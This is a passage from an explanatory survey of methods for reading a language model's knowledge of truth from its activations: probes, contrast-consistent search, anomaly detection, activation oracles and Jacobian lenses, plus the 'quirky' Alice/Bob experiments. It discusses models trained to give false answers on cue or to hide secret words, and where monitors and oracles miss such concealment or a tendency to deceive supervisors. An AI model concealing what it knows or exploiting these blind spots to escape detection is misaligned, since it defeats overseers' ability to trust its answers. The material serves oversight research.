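The third reason narrows the search less than it might seem to. Suppose a model stores *d* separate facts, each in its own coordinate, with +1 for a statement and −1 for its negation. Any list of weights made up of +1s and −1s then gives every statement and its negation opposite scores. There are 2^*d* such lists, or 1,024 for just ten facts, and only one of them matches the truth on every fact. Real models probably don't store facts so separately. But they might group claims by who believes them, and the beliefs of a political party can be as consistent under negation as the truth. Logical consistency can identify the truth only if few such alternatives are prominent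 in the activations. (Telling the model's own view from a human's is a separate problem, which Burns recognised.)

### How a truth representation can emerge in training

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested the first reason by checking whether falsehoods cluster in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event had happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. An article can correctly report that something did not happen, so this is only indirect evidence that false claims cluster.

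They then built an artificial language in which the clustering was perfect. Each training example contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first attribute and use the result to predict the second. If there are very many possible attributes, this check reduces the average prediction error by

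*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving peaks at one bit, when half the examples are true. At ρ = 0.99 it is only about 0.08 bits, but that was enough for the models to learn the check.

Learning happened in two phases. At ρ = 0.99, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true examples from false ones, and at roughly the same time the model began to lower its confidence after a false first attribute. The separation did not appear when every training example was true.

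The model retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and compares it with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the two representations cancel, which leaves a vector of smaller magnitude. The network then rescales the vector to a standard length. This magnifies what remains after a true statement, so the model predicts the next attribute more confidently. The rescaling also makes true and false statements linearly separable.

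Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same phases. Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one way a model can come to represent truth, and probably not the only one. The finding supports Burns's first reason, but "truth" in their experiments means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If most texts repeat a misconception, the same mechanism would mark the misconception as true and the correction as false, and the resulting probe would reproduce the imitative falsehoods that Lin and colleagues described.

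### Three hypotheses about what the model stores

A model might represent the truth while imitating an accurate writer but not while imitating a mistaken one. In the first version of their paper, Mallen and colleagues trained models to judge additions as two characters would. The models judged correctly when the prompt named Alice, but judged as if the first digit of every sum should be one higher when it named Bob. Before running their experiments, the researchers considered three hypotheses about how a model might represent what Alice and Bob believe.

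If knowledge is context-dependent, the model represents a character's beliefs only when that character is in the prompt. It may have one representation of "the character in this prompt would call this true", or a separate representation for each character, active only when that character is present. Either way, a probe could not recover the truth directly from a prompt about Bob.

The second hypothesis, context-independent knowledge, is that the model represents both characters' beliefs in every prompt, and the name only determines which character's beliefs it outputs. A probe could then read Alice's answer while the model was giving Bob's.

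The third hypothesis, which Mallen and colleagues called "Chameleon", is that the model has one central representation in every context and adjusts its output to suit the context. That representation might be of the truth or of some typical writer's beliefs, and reading it would reliably help a supervisor only if it is of the truth.

A probe can be trained on prompts with one character and then applied to prompts with the other. Each hypothesis predicts a different result on the sums where Alice and Bob disagree.

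| Hypothesis | Probe trained with Alice, applied to Bob | Probe trained with Bob, applied to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent, one shared representation | Reports Bob's wrong answers | Reports Alice's right answers |
| Context-dependent, separate representations | Does no better than guessing | Does no better than guessing |
| Context-independent | Reports the right answers | Reports Bob's wrong answers |
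| Central representation, if truthful | Reports the right answers | Does little better than guessing |

The first row is the worst case for decorrelation, because the probe would repeat every one of Bob's mistakes, just as the output does. The probe's training labels could not rule this out, as with the reporter in the SmartVault.

Mallen and colleagues also suggested altering Alice's representation while Bob is in the prompt to see whether the output changes, which could help test the third hypothesis. The output should change if the model builds Bob's answer by adjusting a central representation.

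Each of these hypotheses can be true for some layers or beliefs and false for others. The transfer tests covered in a later section mostly favoured context-independent knowledge in the middle layers. But a model has limited room in its activations, and Mallen and colleagues thought it implausible that a model would represent in most contexts what the actress Jennifer Aniston believes. The truth is more likely to be represented in every context because it helps to predict so many writers.

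### Answers that models encode but do not give

Orgad and colleagues tested whether their probes could find right answers that the models rarely gave. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. When a model usually answered correctly, the probe made little difference. When the model mostly gave the same wrong answer, or was split between a right one and a wrong one, the probe's choice was in some cases 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the usual ways of picking an answer.

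Orgad and colleagues' other main result is evidence against a single truth direction. They trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. On a new dataset, the probes rarely did better than a simple confidence measure based on the model's output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that required similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers concluded that models have several representations of truth for different skills. If so, a probe trained on questions whose answers people can check may fail on harder questions that require a different skill.

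In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge more carefully. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, computed from the model's output probabilities, or internal, computed from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score ranks the answers better than every external one.

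"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with up to 1,000 sampled answers per question. It scored the answers internally with a linear probe on the model's activations, and externally with measures that included the probability of generating an answer and the probability that the model would call it true when asked. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

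One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. When asked to verify answers, it rated "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong answer. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though Gemma never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

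The practical gain was small, partly because the sampled answers often did not include the right one. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The comparison may also favour the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of the same four kinds of question, while the external scores were not. Gekhman and colleagues could test only a few external scores, so a better one might narrow the gap with the probe.

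Some apparent knowledge of this kind could come from the question rather than from anything the model knows. A probe can predict that a model will get an obscure question wrong just by detecting that the question is obscure. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by training probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model will answer correctly. If these probes work as well as probes trained on the second model's own activations, they are using information about the question that any model could represent. This is a serious concern for probes that flag errors across many questions. It matters less when a probe ranks several answers to the same question, as in the two studies above, because the question's difficulty is the same for every answer.

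*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) located one such failure more precisely. Models had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and a single change of meaning made half the conclusions invalid. The correct verdict was still present in the logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before choosing one. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with a ranking score of 0.887. The verdict was lost when the model turned these scores into an answer. This can happen if a model is biased towards "yes". It may answer "yes" to every question but give "yes" a smaller lead over "no" when the conclusion is invalid.

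Here the fault did lie in the last step, as the layer-by-layer account suggests, but a supervisor could get around it without a probe by reading the two output scores and moving the threshold. A general lean towards "yes" cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues in the same way, because adding the same amount to every answer's score does not change the ranking of the answers. Anyone making a claim for a probe should still first compare it with the output scores, not just with the model's answer.

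### Information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that the answer can be calculated from the model's activations. How much this reveals about the model depends on how freely the researcher could choose the probe. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines latent knowledge in a way that puts almost no limit on this choice. By its definition, a model that answers a question incorrectly has latent knowledge of the right answer if, at some layer, some linear function φ scores the right answer above every other candidate.

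Take a question with two candidate answers. Let **h**₁ be the activations when the right answer follows the question, and **h**₂ those when the wrong answer does. Choose the function φ(**h**) = (**h**₁ − **h**₂) · **h**. Then

φ(**h**₁) − φ(**h**₂) = |**h**₁ − **h**₂|²,

which is positive whenever the two sets of activations differ at all. Every model that can tell the two answers apart as strings of text would therefore have latent knowledge of the right one. Swapping **h**₁ and **h**₂ gives a function that prefers the wrong answer, so by the same standard the model also "knows" that. The definition would credit an untrained network with knowledge.

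Requiring one function to work for many questions helps only if there are enough questions. If a layer has 4,096 activations, as in an example from Park and colleagues, a linear function can usually fit any set of answers to up to 4,096 yes-or-no questions, even if the answers are random. Gekhman and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring that the researcher did not fit the scoring function to the fact being tested. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another safeguard, a control task in which the probe has to learn random labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

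Park and colleagues add a causal test to their definition. They push the activations a small distance α along a candidate direction **v** and measure how quickly the log-probability of the correct answer changes:

score = ∂ log *P*(correct answer) / ∂α, at α = 0.

This excludes directions that have no effect on the output, but it does not establish knowledge. A direction that only makes the word "Canberra" more likely would score well even in a model with no information about Australia's capital. Calculating the score also requires knowing the correct answer.

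Even a probe that works on new questions may read information that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer accesses. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this for image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image containing the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

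A probe for truth can also rely on features that have little effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe for a Gemma model into simpler features, using a second network trained to break down activations. The features that contributed most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the model's behaviour was most sensitive to. Removing features important to both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

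A supervisor could benefit from accurate information that the model ignores, but training doesn't reward the model for keeping such information accurate on new kinds of question. This is a good reason to make usefulness to the model's own task a criterion for knowledge, as Christiano and colleagues did. But a probe that reads only the features driving the answer will be wrong whenever the answer is. The most promising target is a representation that the model generally relies on for prediction but that the context overrides in a particular case.

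Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which languages people speak. A linear probe on the model's middle and late layers could separate true sentences from false ones with more than 95% accuracy. Putting two false sentences before a prompt, instead of true ones, made the correct completion about 4.5 times less likely. The researchers then computed a "truth direction", the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, and added three times this difference to one layer. This tended to make the correct completion more likely again, even after the false sentences. The model evidently still had the fact, and the truth direction affected how likely the model was to state it. However, the experiment covered only one simple kind of fact, and adding such a large multiple shows that the model responds to the direction, but not how much it normally relies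 on it.

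## Methods for reading truth from activations

A supervisor who wants to use a model's representation of truth first has to find it among the thousands of numbers in a layer. Researchers have searched for it by using labelled examples, by using the logical relationship between a statement and its negation, and by comparing activations with those from trusted cases. More recently, they have trained language models to describe activations in words. Each method adds its own errors to any already in the model's representation.

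### Supervised probes

A supervised probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. The most common way to train one is logistic regression, which turns the linear score into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*)).

Training adjusts **w** and *b* to make the labels as probable as possible. With few labelled statements, many values of **w** fit the labels perfectly, and a penalty on large weights helps to choose among them. Mallen and colleagues also used this penalty.

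The difference-in-means method needs no such fitting. It averages the activations of the statements labelled true, averages those labelled false, and subtracts:

**w** = **μ**₁ − **μ**₀.

Mallen and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that this direction works better on new kinds of data and for changing a model's behaviour.

Labelling errors do little harm if they are random. Suppose half the statements are true and annotators mislabel a random fraction ε of them. The statements labelled true then have mean activations (1 − ε)**μ**₁ + ε**μ**₀, those labelled false have (1 − ε)**μ**₀ + ε**μ**₁, and the difference is

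(1 − 2ε)(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀).

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the direction is 20% shorter but otherwise unchanged, so the probe ranks statements as before. In practice the direction will also be somewhat noisier, which more data can fix.

Systematic labeling errors change the direction a probe learns. Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer contains one number for whether a statement is true and another for whether people believe it. Each is +1 or −1, and the two agree on 90% of statements. The annotators label statements according to what they believe. Among the statements they call true, the belief number is always 1 and the truth number averages 0.8. The averages for the other statements are −1 and −0.8, so difference-in-means weights truth and belief in the ratio 0.8 to 1. A true statement that people disbelieve then scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the probe classifies it as false, as the annotators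 did.

If the model represents truth twice as strongly, as +2 or −2, the weight on truth also doubles. The same statement then scores 1.6 × 2 − 1 = 2.2, so the probe classifies it as true even though the annotators labeled it false. Logistic regression with a light penalty would still reproduce the annotators' error, because the belief number alone predicts every label. Difference-in-means avoids the error here because it gives weight to everything that correlates with the labels. The drawback is that it will also pick up the topic or style of the statements if those correlate with the labels.

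Training only on statements that annotators are sure about would remove the labelling errors, but truth and human belief would then agree on every example, so the labels still would not distinguish them. If the model represented both equally strongly, the probe would give them equal weight, and a true statement that people disbelieve would score zero.

A supervisor also has to choose a layer, and cannot check which one works best on questions without known answers. Mallen and colleagues take the earliest layer whose AUROC on ordinary test questions is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer reaches 0.90, they choose the first to reach 0.88. They favour earlier layers because probes on late layers often follow the model's output.

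### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses the logic of negation instead of human labels. CCS starts from yes-or-no questions without answers.

For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researcher runs the model once with "Yes" appended and once with "No", and records the activations **h**⁺ and **h**⁻ at the last token. These two inputs form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but they also end in different words, so a probe could give them opposite labels, as negation requires, just by detecting "Yes". To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each **h**⁺, and the average of all the "No" versions from each **h**⁻.

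A linear probe then converts the adjusted activations into two probabilities: *p*⁺, that the "Yes" version is true, and *p*⁻, that the "No" version is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence. Without it, a probe could be perfectly consistent by always giving 0.5. Suppose a probe gives *p*⁺ = 0.8 and *p*⁻ = 0.3 for the cats question. The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. The table compares this with other possible outputs.

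| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer the question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives a probability of 0.75 for "Yes" in the first row.

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups without determining which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50% on a test set. They also suggested a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The group containing that combined claim is then the false one, provided the model can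 evaluate such combinations. Mallen and colleagues instead used labelled examples to identify the true group.

Supervising even one binary choice, the sign of a probe, can make a useless search look successful. Fabien Roger found that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC once someone has chosen the better sign. Mallen and colleagues therefore compared their probes with ten million random ones and found that directions separating true from false reasonably well are fairly common.

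In the original experiments, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models, excluding a sixth model that had already trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one option, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also seemed robust to misleading prompts. Putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual, not because it invited false answers. The wrong answers mostly did not lower the other models' accuracy.

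The contrast pairs turned out to matter more than the loss. Burns and colleagues also tried subtracting the adjusted activations for "No" from those for "Yes" and taking the direction in which these differences vary most. This is principal component analysis, a standard method that has no terms for consistency or confidence, and it was right 70.1% of the time. The two methods have more in common than it seems. If *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the scores of the two versions along some direction, each with mean zero, the variance of their difference is

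E[(*s*⁺)²] + E[(*s*⁻)²] − 2E[*s*⁺*s*⁻].

The first two terms are large when the scores are extreme, much like the confidence term in CCS. The last term raises the total when the two scores have opposite signs, as the consistency term requires. Mallen and colleagues credit this interpretation to Scott Emmons. A researcher who has built pairs that differ in little except truth has therefore already done most of the search.

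Subtracting the averages adds another error. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that all the original experiments used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and that the method can fail when the numbers are unequal. Suppose truth contributes +1 or −1 to an activation and "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions. Truth then contributes 0.8 to the average of the "Yes" versions, and subtracting that average leaves +0.2 for the true statements and −1.8 for the false ones. The variance due to truth drops from 1 to 0.36, so some other difference can dominate the search. Randomly rewording half the questions as their negations would restore the balance on average but add another conspicuous difference in wording.

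*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that, even with balanced answers, the most prominent difference left after the adjustment may not be the model's knowledge.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection can flag an answer as suspect without identifying the right answer, which may be enough for a supervisor. It looks for signs that the model is producing the answer differently from how it produces answers the supervisor trusts. It needs a set of questions with trusted answers, but no examples of false answers.

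The version tested by Mallen and colleagues starts with a truth probe on every layer. For each question, it collects the probes' scores into a list **x**. It then describes the trusted questions by a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean **μ** and covariance matrix **Σ**, which records how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. The output for a new question is the Mahalanobis distance,

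*d* = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)],

which is large when the scores form an unusual combination, even if each is ordinary by itself.

For example, a supervisor might score questions at two layers, one in the middle of the network and one near the end. On the trusted questions, both scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A question that scores +1 in both layers is at a distance of about 1.0, while one that scores +1 in the middle and −1 near the end is at a distance of about 4.5, although neither score is unusual on its own. A supervisor would hope to catch this pattern if the middle layers represent the truth and the later ones override it.

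Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector to easy questions in prompts naming Alice, the truthful character. It then distinguished hard questions in prompts naming Bob, the untruthful character, from hard questions in Alice's prompts with an AUROC of 0.95. But every untruthful case contained the name "Bob", so the detector might have responded partly to the change of character. Using probe scores instead of raw activations reduces this risk but does not remove it.

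An AUROC of 0.95 can still mean many false alarms. If the distances were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a threshold that flagged 10% of truthful answers would catch about 85% of untruthful ones. With 100 untruthful answers among 10,000, the supervisor would receive about 85 correct flags and 990 false ones. Choosing the threshold is also difficult. A supervisor can set it so that few answers to easy questions are flagged, but honest answers to hard questions may also look unusual, especially when they reflect a superhuman model's best reasoning.

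The detector can also miss errors. A model that always gives the answer a person would reach does the same computation on questions where the person is wrong as on the trusted questions, so the detector finds no anomaly. A flag is also poor evidence that an answer is wrong, even on a yes-or-no question, because a model can reach a correct answer through an unusual computation.

### Activation oracles

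Researchers have to train a new probe for every property they want to read. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer, in ordinary English, any question about another model's activations. The researcher inputs the target model's activations and a question such as "Is this statement true?", and the oracle generates an answer.

The oracle is a copy of the target model with some additional training. Its prompt contains one placeholder token for each list of activations **v** taken from the target. After an early layer, the system adds **v** to the oracle's own activations **h** at that placeholder:

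**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| · **v**/|**v**|.

The rescaling gives activations from different layers a similar influence, but any information in the length of **v** is lost.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions that the target model had received. In the second, it classified texts, for example by whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted the tokens before or after the ones whose activations it was given. Examples of the third kind need no human labels, so researchers can generate as many as they like.

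Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models trained to hide something. One set of models gave clues to a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The researchers report that oracles often guess wrongly and, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, frequently answer even when their confidence is low. A supervisor who wants to weigh an oracle's answers against other evidence would have to measure its reliability separately.

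It is also hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. An oracle can use the activations to reconstruct much of the text the model was reading, then answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, known as text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The paper also finds faults in the standard training data and proposes feeding the oracle activations from several layers, but predicts that the largest gains will come from improving the training task that needs no labels.

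To test for text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people. They then gave an oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and asked, for example, about that person's favourite food. Oracles for the three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Oracles can therefore recover some information that the text does not contain. The openly available models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of the answers the models could give. The facts may not have been firmly represented in the activations, which could explain part of this gap, because the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

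### Blind spots for particular concepts

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles for a model with a secret worked worse when trained on that model's activations. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained some oracles on activations from the original model and others on activations from the copies.

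The effect was clearest for copies that gave helpful clues and had trained only on the word game. Oracles trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for those trained on a copy hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy hiding the same word. The 94% is far above the 21% in the earlier experiment, probably in part because the earlier models had spent 90% of their secret-keeping training on ordinary conversation, which may leave a fainter trace. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", while one trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

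The information still reached the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's activations could identify the word it failed to name. Removing the oracle's additional training from a group of middle layers restored more of the word's probability than removing it from other layers. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that training had changed how the oracle reported the concept, not whether it represented it. They do not establish why, but one plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a word present in every training example because the word doesn't help tell the examples apart.

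If that is right, an oracle would be most likely to miss traits that are always present in the model it was trained on, such as a general tendency to deceive its supervisors. Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model might avoid this, if that version did not yet have the tendency. The experiment covers one model and five artificial secrets, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse to reveal the word.

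### Natural language autoencoders and the J-space

Activation oracles need questions with known answers for much of their training. A natural language autoencoder does not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a target model together. The verbalizer turns a list of activations **h** into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor turns *z* back into an estimate of **h**. Training minimises the average of

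|**h** − reconstruction(*z*)|².

The output text is supposed to describe what the activations contain. Both copies first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text the target model was reading. At that stage, the reconstructions account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60 to 80%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompts. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They also found that descriptions can contain false details about the text, such as a king it never mentions, although the general theme is usually right. Claims that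 recur across several neighbouring tokens are more often true.

The objective does not reward the verbalizer for being truthful, or for mentioning what a supervisor most needs to know. If the representation of truth accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out reduces the variance explained by at most one percentage point. The reduction may be even smaller, because the reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's early and middle layers. If the verbalizer writes only that the text calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the reconstructor may infer that this is false and restore the missing part of the activations.

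In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used a different method, the Jacobian lens, which does not require training a second language model. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) describes how it works. For each layer, the lens measures how small changes in that layer's activations **h** affect the final layer's, and averages these effects into a matrix **J**. Multiplying **h** by **J** and passing the product through the model's own output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. High-scoring tokens name concepts that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say. The "J-space" consists of the activations that can be built by adding together a few of the patterns that the lens associates with individual tokens.

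According to Anthropic's summary of the research, patterns in the J-space influence how Claude performs on reasoning tasks, but Claude can recall simple facts without the J-space. So if a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and a supervisor doesn't find "Canberra" in its J-space, the model may still have the correct fact.

Mazaheri found a similar gap between what the lens displays and what the activations contain. A 27-billion-parameter model read passages in various languages and then did tasks, only some of which depended on the language. The language's name ranked higher in the lens when the task depended on it. But even when the task did not, a linear probe could identify the language with an accuracy of 0.575, compared with about 0.09 after shuffling the labels. A strong lens reading also does not mean that the model relies on the concept. Three components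 of the network changed the reading by nearly the same amount, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

The lens finds concepts through their influence on the output, so it can also pick up a word simply because the model is about to output it. If the model's answer is already determined to be "Sydney", a strong reading for "Sydney" may reflect only that answer. The lens would be most informative in layers before the output is determined.

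### Whether a language-model reader shares the model's errors

A linear probe is too simple to store facts such as Australia's capital. If it marks "Canberra" as correct after being trained on different kinds of questions, the target model must have done most of the computation. An activation oracle can store the capital in its own weights, so its correct answer is weaker evidence that the target model's activations represent the truth.

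If the oracle reconstructs the sentence from the activations and then judges it from its own knowledge, the supervisor is getting a second answer from a retrained copy of the model. The copy will tend to share the model's misconceptions, as even models from different companies often do. It could still help where the model represents the truth internally but has learned to output something else, if the oracle's training has undone that tendency. But the supervisor could get the same benefit without activations, by training a copy to answer questions honestly and giving it the text.

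To test whether an oracle is an independent source, researchers can train a second copy of the model on the same questions, giving it the text in place of the activations, and score both on questions with known answers. If the oracle makes the same mistakes as the text-only copy, it adds nothing to that copy's answers. It adds independent information when it is right and the text-only copy is wrong. The invented biographies are a test of this kind, since a copy that had never learned them could not answer from a name alone.

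Comparing the oracle with a linear probe can reveal a different failure, in which the oracle omits information. In the experiment with hidden words, probes found information that was missing from the oracles' replies, and a supervisor who read only those replies would not have known that anything was missing. Natural language autoencoders need the same check, because their descriptions can leave out whether a claim is true without making the reconstruction much worse.

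## Tests of whether the reading stays right when the answer is wrong

To compare a probe's errors with a model's, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, and they need to know which answers are wrong. Ordinary models make such errors unpredictably, so Mallen and colleagues trained models to make them on cue.

### The quirky models

Mallen and colleagues built 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each. In five sets, the question is whether a piece of arithmetic is correct. The others cover capital cities, hemispheres, city populations, book authorship, school science, the sentiment of product reviews, and whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Every question has a correct answer and a second answer that comes from a false rule. They trained models, which they call "quirky", to give the correct answer when the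 prompt named Alice and the false rule's answer when it named Bob.

In one set, the question is whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere. Bob answers yes if the city's longitude is above zero, meaning it is east of Greenwich. Alice and Bob therefore agree about Berlin, but Bob puts New York in the south and Sydney in the north.

Mallen and colleagues wanted rules that resembled plausible mistakes, and avoided simply reversing the correct answers. This makes the test more informative. To give the opposite of the truth, a model would first need to work out the truth, so finding it in the activations would be no surprise. But a model can apply Bob's rule about longitude without working out which hemisphere the city is in.

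They trained eight base models separately on each of the 12 sets, which produced 96 quirky models. Six of the base models were Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. To change the models as little as possible, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

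They also ranked the questions by difficulty. Questions about cities count as harder when the city is smaller, and most arithmetic questions count as harder when the smaller of the two numbers is larger. Questions about science, sentiment and sentence pairs count as harder when the Pythia models were worse at predicting the correct answer. They call the easiest quarter of each set "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

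### From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones

A supervisor can label only questions that people can check, and the model probably answers those truthfully because developers can train it to. In the most important experiment, which imitates this situation, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts, then applied them to hard questions in Bob's. The training data included no hard questions and no prompts in which the model was following the false rule.

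The researchers measured success by the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor represents how well the model's answers track the truth when it answers as Bob, and the ceiling represents how well they track it when it answers as Alice. Some models had not fully learned to distinguish the two characters, so Mallen and colleagues estimated both values from probes on the last layer instead of from the answers. They report that this made little difference.

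On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing, and the ceiling averaged 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, uses the activations for both possible answers. It reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the researchers kept the change from Alice to Bob but removed the change from easy to hard questions, the method recovered 89% of the gap.

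| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 66% | 54% |
| Principal component analysis on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

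Even the weakest methods recovered more than half the gap, so the results do not depend on one favourable choice of probe. Larger and more capable base models also tended to give better results.

The probes missed some of the available information. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe directly on the correct answers in Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new questions, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe in Alice's prompts. Learning to answer as Bob had therefore hardly reduced the information about the truth that a linear probe could extract. The other probes seem to have done worse mainly because they had to learn from easier questions in a different context. A supervisor would face the same limitation, because training directly on Bob's hard questions requires knowing the answers.

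Probes trained on Bob's labels also kept following Bob's rule when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. This fits the hypothesis of context-independent knowledge, under which the model represents both characters' answers no matter which one it is about to give.

The averages combine very different results across subjects. The best method recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres and for sentiment, but 49% for subtraction and 40% for school science. For capital cities the share was minus 103%, because the models barely learned Bob's rule there. The floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a probe slightly below the floor gets a large negative score.

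The step from easy to hard questions was also fairly small. The ceiling was 0.89 for questions of all difficulties and 0.87 for hard ones, so the hard questions were only slightly harder for the models. The step from questions whose answers people can check to questions no person can answer may be much larger.

### Where the probes failed

A supervisor would have trouble noticing when probes on the later layers follow Bob's answers instead of the truth, because only the easy questions come with labels. Supervised probes that did equally well on Alice's easy questions could do very differently on Bob's hard ones. Choosing the earliest layer that works nearly as well as the best one avoided much of the problem in these models, but it may not work in a model with a different structure or training.

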